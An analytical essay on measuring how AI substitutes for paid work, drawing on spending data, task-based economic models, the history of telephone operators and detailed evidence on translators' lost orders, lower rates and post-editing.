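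Substitution is easier to detect by combining data on AI use with data on hiring. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 report with Upwork, looks at what people use ChatGPT for and what they hire freelancers for. It found shifting demand for freelance services and larger budgets for AI-related projects. A fall in postings for the activities where ChatGPT use has risen most is better evidence of substitution than either trend alone, though it does not show that the same clients switched from freelancers to ChatGPT.

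### *Payrolls to Prompts*

A firm's spending records can show it cutting one budget and raising another. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used records from Ramp, an expense management company where Stevens is director of applied science. Thousands of companies make purchases with Ramp's cards or pay bills through it. According to Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, freelancers are a natural place to look for early substitution because clients can let a contract expire without severance and the work usually consists of well-defined tasks.

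The data run from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. Stevens included only firms that had paid an online labor marketplace, such as Upwork, Fiverr or Toptal, in each of the first two quarters of 2022, and counted payments to OpenAI and Anthropic as AI spending. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while AI's share rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that had paid a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 paid none three years later.

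These trends could have separate causes, and every firm gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there was no untreated group. Stevens therefore compared firms by how much they had relied on freelancers, on the theory that heavy users had more to gain from trying AI. In simplified form, the model is

sᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + δₜ·Eᵢ + error

where sᵢₜ is the share of firm i's spending in quarter t that goes to marketplaces or, in a second regression, to AI. The term αᵢ captures permanent differences between firms, and γₜ captures whatever affected all firms in that quarter. Eᵢ is the firm's exposure group, based on marketplaces' share of its spending in the second quarter of 2022. The coefficient δₜ then shows how much more the share changed at exposed firms than at the least exposed. Dividing the AI coefficient by the marketplace coefficient gives the extra AI spending for each dollar cut from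 freelance work.

In the most exposed group, the figure was $0.03 in the third quarter of 2025. In the next group it was $0.30, but that result was statistically significant only in the final quarter. Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between the two.

The lower estimate is less precise than it looks. Three cents on the dollar implies a 33-fold saving, but the paper reports 20- to 25-fold. In its results for the top group, the AI share rose 0.8 percentage points and the marketplace share fell 15 points, which implies about five cents. The paper also calls its groups quartiles but describes the top one as firms with at least 75 percent of their spending on marketplaces. If that description is right, the estimate comes from very unusual companies.

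The figure also may not measure a saving. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 less on freelancers and $3,000 more on AI. If AI now does all the work that the $100,000 paid for, it costs 3 percent as much as the freelancers did. But the firm's spending would look the same if AI did a tenth of that work and the firm dropped the rest, and AI would then cost 30 percent as much as freelancers for the work it did. A diversion ratio in dollars would be misleading for the same reason. Only 3 percent of the freelancers' lost revenue would go to AI companies, even if AI took over all the lost jobs.

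Across all the firms, the AI share rose by 2.85 percentage points while the marketplace share fell by 0.52, which is about $5.50 of new AI spending for every dollar cut from freelance work. Most of the AI spending evidently went to other things. Stevens tries to isolate the part that replaced freelancers by comparing groups, so the estimate depends on how well that comparison works.

Stevens also left out Google, Microsoft and Meta because their AI products were hard to separate from the rest of what they sell, and could not observe all the costs of bringing the work in-house, such as extra engineers. Invoices don't show the time employees spend prompting and checking. Counting these costs would raise the estimated cost of replacing a dollar of freelance work.

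The comparison between groups has a more serious problem, because Stevens measured exposure by the starting level of the outcome. A firm that hired a freelancer to build its website in spring 2022 would count as highly exposed, and its freelance spending would fall once the site was finished, with or without AI. Limiting the sample to firms that used marketplaces in early 2022 has a similar effect, because some would have stopped by 2025 anyway and firms that started later are excluded. The data begin in 2021, so they include no earlier group that would show how quickly firms normally stop.

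Stevens reports that the most exposed firms spent significantly more on marketplaces in late 2021 than in early 2022, so part of the decline may have begun before ChatGPT. The paper also dates ChatGPT's release to October 2022 and starts measuring its effect in the third quarter, though OpenAI released it at the end of November.

Stevens argues that the later drop was much larger and lasted longer than the early difference. Together with the rise in AI spending at the same firms, this makes some substitution likely. The size of the effect is much less certain. The two estimates differ tenfold, and that gap probably understates the uncertainty because both share the same design.

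Stevens also cautions that total demand for labor may not fall even when firms replace freelancers. Ramp's summary repeats the caution but then predicts that AI will create more roles than it destroys, which the spending data cannot show. A later study, *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026), matched Ramp's records to workforce data for more than 21,000 US firms. Firms in the top third for early AI spending per employee, about $30 a month, increased their headcount by about 10 percent over two years and entry-level headcount by 12 percent. Firms that spent less on AI saw no significant change. AI adopters were already larger and growing faster, so some of that hiring might have happened without AI.

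The two findings are compatible. A firm that stopped using Upwork and hired a junior marketer to write the same copy with ChatGPT would count as substitution in Stevens's data and as growth in Kharazian's.

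## How replacement turns into job loss or lower pay

A freelancer who loses an order to AI does not necessarily lose income. They may do other work for the same client, find clients who could not afford them before, or move to another trade. The harm therefore depends on how much paid work remains, how many jobs it supports, what those jobs pay, and what happens to the people who have to leave.

### The task model

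The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model production as a set of tasks that firms assign to people or machines. As the economist Joshua Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, automation in their model has a displacement effect, because machines take over tasks that people did. It also has a productivity effect, because cheaper production can raise sales and with them the need for people in the remaining tasks. The new-task effect, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement, is the demand for labor in new tasks that people do better than machines.

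Market substitution mainly measures displacement. But The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026) describes five kinds of technology, and only those that create new tasks unambiguously make human skills more valuable.

New tasks do not always go to the people who lost the old ones. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*, the economist David Autor found that 64.5 percent of the tasks that disappeared from US occupations between 1977 and 2018 were routine, while 75.6 percent of the added tasks were abstract. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* points out that new work tends to pay a premium because few people have the expertise for it. The same shortage of expertise means that few displaced workers can start it immediately.

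### Price and demand

Suppose people spend 1,000 hours a month providing a service, and their labor is its only cost. AI then takes over half the hours in every order at no cost, and competition halves the price. If the price elasticity of demand is a constant ε, sales grow by a factor of 2^ε. Each order needs half as much human work, so total hours change by a factor of

½ × 2^ε = 2^(ε−1)

| Price elasticity (ε) | Orders, compared with before | Human hours, compared with before | Services that may be similar |
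|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141% | 71% | Tax returns, payroll |
| 1 | 200% | 100% | Wills, leases and other everyday legal work |
| 2 | 400% | 200% | Captions for online video, software for small firms |

Few services have a well-measured elasticity, so the last column is a judgment based on how people buy. A household files one tax return a year whatever the price, and a cheaper service would mostly attract people who now do their own. Many people go without a lawyer because of the cost, but each person needs few wills. Most online videos have no captions, and small firms could use far more software than they can afford.

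In all three rows, AI does half of the work that firms used to pay people for, and clients still place every order with a firm that employs people. Measured substitution among firms and among clients is therefore each the same at every elasticity, but hours fall by 29 percent in one case and double in another.

The calculation also assumes that sellers pass on the whole saving to customers. If they keep it all, sales don't change and hours fall to 500 at any elasticity. If they cut the price by only a quarter, hours fall to 889 even at an elasticity of 2. Extra sales also create work for people only if people still do part of each order. The imagined podcast tool replaced freelancers on 700 of 1,000 transcripts. If its low price led podcasters to order another 50,000, the tool would produce those too, and the freelancers would still have 300.

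### Jobs whose tasks depend on one another

If AI takes over a fifth of a job's hours, the simplest forecast is that four people can now do the work of five. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, argue that this is wrong when the quality of one task affects the value of the others. The name refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, and the idea comes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. If a job has n tasks of quality q, its output is their product:

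Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose output is the product of the quality of five tasks, and the quality of each human task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it. A worker divides ten hours equally among the tasks, and each has a quality of 1, so output is 1. AI then takes over one task and does it equally well. The worker now has 2.5 hours for each of the other four, so their quality rises to 1.25 and output rises to 1.25⁴, or 2.44. The simple forecast would have output per worker rise only to 1.25. Even if the AI did its task at 41 percent of the worker's original quality, output would not fall.

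Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. They conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another, and that a worker's income can rise while AI takes over part of the job. The size of the gain depends on the strong assumption that 25 percent more time always makes a task 25 percent better. That might be roughly true of preparing for a negotiation, up to a point, but a payroll clerk can't improve a correct payslip by spending longer on it.

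Higher output per worker still means fewer jobs if customers do not buy more. The number of tasks in a job also affects when firms choose to automate, as the economist Alex Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. If the worker still has 19 other tasks, the firm saves only a little of their time, but if it is the worker's last task, the firm saves the whole wage. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who have at least seven or eight different tasks. By the same reasoning, a job with many tasks can become more valuable for years and then disappear quickly, so low disruption so far is weak evidence of low disruption later.

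*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives a formula for how many jobs disappear altogether. If AI can do a share β of all tasks, and a job has τ core tasks drawn independently from them, the chance that AI can do the whole job is β^τ. At β = 0.9, this is 81 percent for a job with two core tasks and 35 percent for one with ten. At β = 0.99, the chances are 98 and 90 percent. The tasks in one job usually resemble one another, so the formula probably exaggerates how much having many tasks protects a job. Near full automation in this model, total labor income shrinks in step with the number of jobs, so the average pay of people who still have jobs need not collapse, and a survey of their pay alone could miss most of the loss.

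### The expertise the leftover tasks need

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) explains why equally automatable jobs can have opposite outcomes. Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. The accounting clerks were left mostly with solving problems that required training, while the inventory clerks were left with counting, stocking and weighing, which most people can do. As a result, fewer people qualified for accounting clerk jobs and more qualified for inventory clerk jobs.

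| United States | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They estimated the expertise in each task from its written description, on the theory that descriptions of specialized tasks use rare words specific to one field. In occupations that lost their simpler tasks, pay rose and employment fell relative to other occupations. The reverse happened in occupations that lost expert tasks.

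Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the accounting clerks. Businesses may already have had all the bookkeeping they needed, so they needed fewer clerks as clerks became more productive. Their model rules this out by assuming an elasticity above 1. Some of the rise in average pay could also reflect lower-paid clerks leaving the occupation.

A measure of disruption based on job counts would miss what happened to inventory clerks. Their number almost tripled, but typical pay in the occupation fell by 13 percent. A substitution measure has a similar weakness, because it counts how much work AI takes over but not whether that work was the skilled part of the job.

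### What happened to telephone operators

Early telephone operators connected each call by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, the largest US employer in 1920, replaced most of them with dial telephones and mechanical switches. Inventors had developed the switches in the 1880s, but AT&T began its decades-long conversion only in the late 1910s. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to interdependent tasks, because the operators' work was tied to nearly everything else the company did.

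Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that when a city switched to dial telephone service, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. They studied 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched by 1940. Similar cities often switched at very different times, such as Lawrence, Massachusetts, in 1924 and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939, which allowed a comparison like the one between staggered launches. Operator jobs had made up about 2 percent of employment for young, white, American-born women, but turnover was so high that the lost openings may have affected 10 to 15 percent of some cohorts.

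Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual telephone operators from one census to the next, using family trees to trace women who had changed their names when they married. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched to dial service were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to still be operators than those in other cities. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who still worked were in occupations that typically paid about 5 percent less, and were 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. An earlier government survey of 78 displaced operators found that 51 had jobs a year later, though many had been unemployed in between and earned less.

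Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. They were about as likely to have a job as those in other cities (an estimated difference of 0.03 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.43). More of them became secretaries and typists or worked in restaurants. The youngest, aged 16 to 20, more often took restaurant jobs, and their occupations typically paid about 2 percent less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in wages, but they could not rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

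The recovery came from growth in secretarial jobs in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross interpret as the new-task effect. Cheaper telephone service does not explain it. Phone companies typically raised their rates after a switch to dialing, citing the cost of the equipment, and dialing saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. The new-task effect was weaker in manufacturing cities, where employers mostly hired men. Employment fell after a switch in places where the early Great Depression was most severe.

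A substitution measure would have correctly identified the danger to women working as telephone operators in 1920. It would have been a poor predictor of what happened to younger women, who faced the loss of the same jobs but had not yet built careers around them.

### How quickly and how easily workers can move

The reallocation rate is the share of workers who leave an affected occupation for other work each year. It determines how long too many workers compete for the remaining work. In the first row of the demand table, hours fall to 71 percent of their previous level. If 1,000 people did the work before, 10 percent leave each year and nobody joins, there are 193 too many workers after one year, 103 after two and 22 after three. If 25 percent leave each year instead, there are 43 too many after one year and none after two.

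If the same fall in demand is spread evenly over four years, the 10 percent of workers who leave each year are enough to prevent a surplus, and firms can still hire a few beginners. Economic models of how fast to deploy AI build on this relationship. But workers who leave may take worse jobs, so a high reallocation rate does not by itself mean they did well.

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) estimates how well workers could cope if they lost their jobs. It scores 356 US occupations, which cover 95.9 percent of workers, on four characteristics: workers' savings, how well their skills fit other and growing occupations, the density of their local labor markets, and the share of workers aged 55 or older. The index averages the four with equal weights and ranks each occupation from 0 to 100 percent.

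The choice of characteristics follows research on job loss. People with savings can search longer instead of taking the first offer. Displaced workers aged 55 to 64 are 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. Workers who move to more skilled jobs catch up with their expected earnings within seven years, while those who move to less skilled jobs never do. The evidence on education is mixed, and some studies find larger wage losses among graduates.

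Occupations with high exposure scores also tend to rank high on this index, with a correlation of 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million are in the quarter with the least capacity to adapt, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs.

| Occupation | Exposure | Capacity to adapt | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
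| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100% | 111,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29% | 53,000 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14% | 1.7 million |

Manning and Aguirre stress that their index does not predict who will lose a job. Occupational averages also hide differences between, for example, a 30-year-old translator with savings and a 60-year-old without. The research behind the index mostly studied job losses that left the rest of the economy largely unchanged. If AI displaces workers in many occupations at once, skills that transfer easily today may lead to jobs that are also disappearing.

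### Would far superior AI be better for workers?

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that workers should hope any AI that takes their jobs is much better at them than they are. Very efficient machines make their output cheap, so people spend little on it and more on whatever machines cannot do. Economists call this shift in spending Baumol's cost disease. Farming once employed 80 to 90 percent of US workers and now employs less than 2 percent. Yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher than in the late eighteenth century, and labor still receives about two-thirds of national income.

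An AI that is only slightly cheaper than people would cause the same job losses but lower prices very little. The table below tests this using the demand example. AI takes over some of the work in each order, and competition makes firms pass the saving on to customers.

| Human hours, compared with before | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half the work, 10% more cheaply than people | 51% | 53% | 55% |
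| AI does half the work for free | 71% | 100% | 200% |
| AI does 90% of the work for free | 32% | 100% | 1,000% |

If the set of tasks AI does stays fixed, cheaper AI is better for workers at every elasticity of demand. But an AI that far exceeds people will probably take over more tasks as well, which leaves workers worse off where demand is inelastic. If it takes over every task in an order, workers have no hours left, however many more orders the lower price brings.

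Lower prices are also poor compensation for someone who has lost their income. If a displaced worker spends 1 percent of their budget on the service they used to provide, making it free saves them 1 percent of that budget. The bottlenecks that keep people employed also limit the savings for consumers. AI Frontiers notes that corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while corn chips cost about $4. Free corn would cut the price of the chips by at most 2.5 percent.

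The article concedes that displaced workers may end up in worse jobs, and that fast automation can overwhelm them. In England in 1830, farm laborers who had lost their winter work to threshing machines rioted and destroyed equipment, though there was little unrest in areas with other jobs. The rise in incomes since then did not help those laborers. The argument is therefore strongest for workers as a whole in the long run, as long as some important work still needs people, and much weaker for the people an AI product replaces.

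### When equal substitution causes unequal disruption

If AI takes over 30 percent of the paid work in each of two trades, workers will be hurt less in the trade where people still do part of each order, competition lowers prices, and cheaper service attracts many new buyers. Lower prices and new buyers don't help the workers if people no longer do part of each order. Pay can fall even where these conditions create more jobs, if AI takes over the skilled part of the work. If it takes over the simple part, those who stay may earn more while beginners struggle to get in.

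The same loss of jobs does more harm to the workers who have to leave if it happens faster than people normally leave the trade, if the workers are older or have few savings, or if other employers nearby are not hiring. A recession can turn a manageable loss into lasting unemployment, and a developer cannot know when the next one will come.

Some of these conditions are easier to check before a release than others. Public surveys cover workers' ages and savings, and a developer can test whether its product finishes an order or leaves part of it to a person. Demand growth is harder to estimate before prices fall, and new tasks may appear in industries that nobody was monitoring.

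## Evidence from translation

Translators have faced competition from software for longer than most office workers have. Babel Fish offered free translation online in 1997. Google launched Translate in 2006, released it as a phone app in 2010, and rebuilt it around a neural network in 2016. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also translates, in November 2022. Each release gave buyers a better alternative to paying a translator, so researchers can compare the translation trade before and after several of them.

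### US cities after the 2010 app

*Lost in translation* (VoxEU, March 2025) summarizes a study by Llanos-Paredes and Frey of 695 local labor markets in the United States that took up Google Translate to different degrees after 2010. They used local interest in Google Translate as the measure of use and found that employment of translators was weaker where interest was higher.

Simply comparing cities could hide any harm from Google Translate, because a city with many new immigrants may both use it more and need more interpreters. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore used an instrumental variable, something that changes how much people use the tool but affects translators' jobs in no other way. If employment still falls with the part of use that the instrument explains, the tool is the more likely cause. They also ran placebo regressions to test for the effect where it should not exist, and both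 checks supported the finding.

According to lecture notes on Coconote, a note-taking site, each 1 percent increase in machine translation use cut growth in translator employment by 0.7 percentage points. Frey, in an essay on the study, puts the loss at about 28,000 jobs that employers never created between 2010 and 2023. The overall number of jobs was still rising for much of that time, so the loss would not have been visible in the total. Michigan Public (2024) reports that US jobs for translators and interpreters grew by 49.4 percent between 2008 and 2018.

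The effect also reached people who are not translators. Frey and Llanos-Paredes analyzed millions of job advertisements and found that employers in areas with heavy use of machine translation asked less often for skills in Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese. The decline was milder in IT and engineering. A measure based on translation orders would miss this loss, because a bilingual receptionist can lose a hiring advantage to AI without any client canceling an order.

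The study covers both jobs and pay, but its clearest result is about jobs. On pay, the June 2026 *Financial Times* newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation* found that US translators' earnings relative to the national average peaked around 2010, then declined, and are now consistently below that average for the first time.

The 28,000 figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The study compares places, so a national total requires an assumption about what would have happened with no machine translation anywhere. Translators also work remotely, so if Californians stop hiring a translator in Ohio, the loss appears in Ohio and the comparison understates the effect. But online platforms made it easier to hire cheaper translators abroad in the same years. If the cities that did so most also used Google Translate most, the estimate is too high unless the instrument removes that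 difference. The design also cannot show whether the people who did not become translators found better jobs.

### Freelance platforms after 2016 and 2022

Google's neural translation system covered some languages before others, which allowed a cleaner comparison. An early version of a study by Yilmaz and colleagues, *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, found that orders on a large freelance platform fell considerably for the languages the system covered. For the same release, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* reports that translators' earnings fell without significant changes in price. Translators seem to have lost orders before they cut their rates.

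The journal version, *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, compares that release with ChatGPT's, using transactions from 2016 to 2017 and from 2022 to 2023. It separates ordinary translation from transcreation, in which the translator adapts a text, such as an advertising slogan, to another culture. Google's system reduced demand for ordinary translation and had no detectable effect on transcreation. ChatGPT reduced demand for both, and by more than Google's system had. An estimate of substitution made in 2017 would have shown creative work to be safe and would have been out of date within six years.

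Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, followed freelancers on one platform from May to October 2022 and from January to October 2023. They matched translators with freelancers in construction design, a field that ChatGPT had barely touched, on experience, ratings, prices and past jobs. The matched sample had 2,276 people. They estimated the loss in three ways, with these results for the translators:

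| Method | Jobs accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison with matched construction designers | −9% | −30% |
| Same, allowing each market its own trend | −6% | −24% |
| Weighted mix of comparison freelancers (synthetic control) | −5% | −15% |

The loss appears under every method, but the widely quoted 30 percent is the highest estimate and depends partly on a technical choice. Freelancers in the full translation sample had no translation job in about four fifths of the months. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, a calculation with logarithms needs an adjustment, such as adding one dollar to every month's earnings, and the choice of adjustment affects the resulting percentage. The same procedure implies that ChatGPT raised photographers' earnings by 177 percent, which is hard to believe. Construction designers may also have had a bad year for unrelated reasons, in which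 case comparing translators with them understates what translators lost.

#### When AI stops helping

In the same study web developers gained 6 percent more jobs. Qiao and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which AI lowers a freelancer's costs but also lets some clients do without one. Let a be the share of the work that AI can do, c a freelancer's cost per job without AI, and S(a) the size of the market, which shrinks as AI improves. With n competing freelancers, each completes

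q = (S(a) − (1 − a)·c) ÷ (b·(n + 1))

jobs, where b measures how fast the price falls as supply grows. Better AI raises q as long as it cuts costs faster than it shrinks the market. The point where the two effects balance is the inflection point, after which every improvement hurts.

For example, let S(a) = 100 − 60a² and c = 40. The inflection point is then at a = ⅓.

| Share of the work AI can do | Jobs per freelancer (before AI = 100) |
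|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| ⅓ | 111 |
| ⅔ | 100 |
| 1 | 67 |

When AI does two thirds of the work, freelancers in this example are exactly as busy as before AI. A survey at that point would find no disruption, though every further improvement in AI will reduce the number of jobs they get. If the model is right, a developer needs to know the direction of change as well as the current level of substitution.

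Qiao and colleagues tested the idea on 13 markets by estimating the effects of ChatGPT's first release and of GPT-4, which followed in March 2023. As the model predicts, no market moved from harm to benefit. But the first release had harmed only three, so there were few chances for a reversal. Four other markets, including contract law and financial planning, seemed to move from benefit to harm. None of those four declines in jobs was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and all four markets still had more work than before ChatGPT, relative to construction design. The inflection point is a plausible explanation of why translators and developers fared differently, but the evidence for a general law is thin. Qiao and colleagues say the model cannot predict where the point lies.

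The journal version, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, has the same main findings. Later data from other platforms point to a larger loss. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's Online Labour Index, cited in the *Financial Times*, new translation projects on major marketplaces fell by almost 50 percent in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

### Faster work at lower rates

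AI makes translators faster, which should raise their hourly pay. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested this on 300 professionals recruited through Freelancer and Fiverr. They translated short business, academic and literary texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Merali gave each of them one of 13 language models or, in a control group, no AI. Experienced translators with no stake in which model was used graded the results.

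Translators without AI took about ten minutes per text. Those with any model took 31 percent less time, and their grades were no worse. The models differed in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the time by a further 12.3 percent, raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations and raised earnings per minute by 16.1 percent. Translators who had been slow on a first text without AI cut their time by 21.1 percent per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9 percent for the fast ones. Merali calls the slow group low-skilled and the fast group high-skilled, based only on their speed.

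Earnings per minute rose in the experiment because Merali paid the same with or without AI, $10 for the whole set of texts plus $2 for each text that scored at least six out of seven. Many agencies have cut their rates instead. They now have a machine translate first and pay a person to correct the draft, an arrangement called machine translation post-editing. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the *Financial Times* that one large agency paid $5 per minute of video for translation and $1.50 for post-editing. Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, reported cuts of about 50 percent per word.

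Merali's average time saving does not make up for cuts of that size. A translator who earned $40 an hour would earn about $29 after a 50 percent cut in rates and a 31 percent saving in time. With the same time saving, the subtitle agency's cut would leave the translator earning about $17. The strongest models saved more time than the average, but a translator whose rate halves must finish in half the time to earn the same per hour. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, told the *Financial Times* that careful post-editing is "two or three times harder than pure translation work", because the editor has to check two texts at once.

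Post-editing also changes who does the work. In the terms Autor and Thompson use for clerks, AI has taken over the expert part of the job and left a part that more people can do. The *Financial Times* reports that many experienced translators refuse post-editing and that less skilled people replace them. This may help explain why experienced freelancers lost more jobs than inexperienced ones in Qiao and colleagues' data, though experienced translators also had more orders to lose.

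Some companies have started to drop human editors altogether. Merali's experiment cannot capture this change, because working faster does not help an editor whose client has stopped paying for editing.

### Medical, legal, literary and spoken work

The losses vary by type of work, mostly according to how serious an error would be. Ara Balears' *Now I do believe that machines can affect my profession* describes a market where simple, low-risk texts have disappeared and difficult or sensitive ones remain. Cuennet, a Swiss translator who works for government agencies, NGOs and companies, told the newspaper that clients now machine-translate the easy texts. The work left for translators is therefore harder on average.

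Medical work has held up best. Ana Guerberof Arenas of the University of Groningen (2025) argues that a doctor who suspects a serious problem will want a human interpreter. Huxiu's *AI翻译冲击下* ("Under the impact of AI translation", July 2026) follows Anna, a translation company founder who moved into medical work. Anna can now charge direct clients up to 8,000 yuan for a day of high-end interpreting, compared with 3,500 in 2017. Over the same period, typical rates for written translation fell from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200.

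Legal translators have some protection where the law requires a human translator, but the *Financial Times*' example of halved rates includes legal texts. In literature, the evidence on transcreation suggests that creativity protects translators less than it did before ChatGPT. Kronenberg (2025), in *Are Translators Necessary?*, discusses a Dutch publisher's plan to translate commercial fiction with AI. Publishers are likely to start with commercial fiction because a clumsy sentence does them less harm in a thriller than in a prize-winning novel.

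Spoken work has declined too, though probably later than written translation. In Qiao and colleagues' platform data, completed jobs in language tutoring and interpretation fell by about 18 percent relative to construction design. According to Huxiu, AI subtitles have taken over small and medium-sized events in China, and interpreters there have lost at least 20 percent of their orders. The pandemic and the departure of foreign companies also contributed to that loss.

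### What translators report

Frey cites a 2024 survey in which more than 75 percent of translators expected generative AI to reduce their income, and Ara Balears cites surveys in which more than a third had already lost commissions or income to it. The newest detailed survey is from Bowker and Rodrigues's *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (2026). They invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of the province's professional association to take it in November and December 2025. Of the 499 who started, 175 finished.

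Many respondents reported losing work, and most said their work was shifting toward post-editing. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4 percent were considering it and 17.8 percent were undecided. Still, 44 percent had mixed feelings about AI and more than a quarter felt positive.

Only about 6 percent of the members finished the survey, and people with strong feelings may have been the most likely to do so. Translators who had already left the profession probably did not receive it, which would bias the results the other way. Nearly half of the respondents had more than twenty years of experience and only 2 percent had less than three, so the survey provides little direct evidence about beginners. One indirect sign is that 23 of the 48 respondents who could supervise student placements were less willing to do so than before or no longer willing.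 Quebec requires a placement in the degrees that lead to certification.

Bowker and Rodrigues compare their results with surveys in Europe. In the United Kingdom, post-editing made up 23.5 percent of translators' work on average, and those who did more of it were less likely to consider their pay fair. In a 2022 French survey, taken mostly before ChatGPT, 57 percent refused post-editing work because it was dull or badly paid. The survey questions differed too much between countries to establish a trend, but the complaints about post-editing were similar across countries.

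### Human parity and the timing of losses

Translation had a famous benchmark result years before ChatGPT. In March 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Chinese to English News Translation* that raters could not distinguish their system's quality from that of professional translators. Later that year, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk reported in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* that raters preferred the human versions when shown whole documents instead of single sentences. In 2020, Popel and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* that another system had come close to professionals on news, and Qiao and colleagues cite this result as evidence of what AI can do.

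| Date | Test results and releases | Translators' work |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Google releases the Translate app, well below professional quality | US job growth slows and relative pay peaks |
| 2016 | Google switches to a neural network | Online orders fall in the languages it covers; transcreation unaffected |
| 2018–2020 | Researchers claim human parity on news | US employment is still well above its 2008 level |
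| 2022–2024 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Online projects fall by almost half, and transcreation declines as well |

A regulator who waited for human parity would have acted eight years after the first measured losses. In 2010, Google's free app was good enough for buyers who could tolerate errors. The parity claims concerned research systems tested on news, and nobody has shown that they caused a separate drop in orders. This sequence supports the predictive claim on timing, because the losses followed products rather than test scores, and buyers could use those products easily.

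Capability still mattered, since only the more capable ChatGPT hurt transcreation. The translation evidence also does not show that substitution identifies trades at risk better than benchmarks or exposure scores do. Merali notes that Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores already placed translators at or near the top of all occupations. All three measures would have identified translators as at risk, so only trades where the measures disagree can show whether substitution is better.

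### What buyers gained

Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users (Colliander, 2026, *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, "AI translates a trillion words a month"). Even at one cent a word, far below a professional rate, that much translation would cost $120 billion a year. The whole US translation industry had revenue of $37 billion in 2021, according to Frey. Most of those trillion words must therefore be new demand, from people reading a menu or a foreign news story who would never have hired a translator.

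The best evidence of the value of machine translation comes from eBay, which in 2014 introduced a system to translate listings for Spanish-speaking buyers in Latin America. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019) compared US exports on eBay to those countries with exports to countries the system did not cover, and estimated that the system raised exports by 10.9 percent. Few sellers would have paid a translator for the title of a used camera lens, so translators probably lost very little work to the system.

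Withholding or delaying a translation tool would have had disadvantages for those buyers and sellers too. Frey expects cheap translation to help small firms in cities such as Nairobi and Dhaka sell services abroad. But the same countries have many online freelancers, and the *Financial Times* points out that AI now threatens the work they gained in the 2010s.

Buyers may gain less than they think. Experts cited by Colliander warn that errors become harder to find as machine translations read more naturally. A client who can't read the target language can't tell whether the cheap version was good enough, so their choice reflects a belief about its quality that may be wrong.

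### What counts of jobs miss

A headcount can reveal little about market substitution, as China's translation industry illustrates. Fan (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' livelihoods?"), reports on a talk about the country's 2026 industry survey. The industry's output shrank in 2025, while its workforce grew by 0.9 percent to about 6.87 million. Companies delivered close to 30 percent of translation tasks with no human involvement and post-edited machine output for about 40 percent. The output figure excludes technology firms that sell AI translation, so some of the missing revenue has moved to companies not counted as part of the industry.

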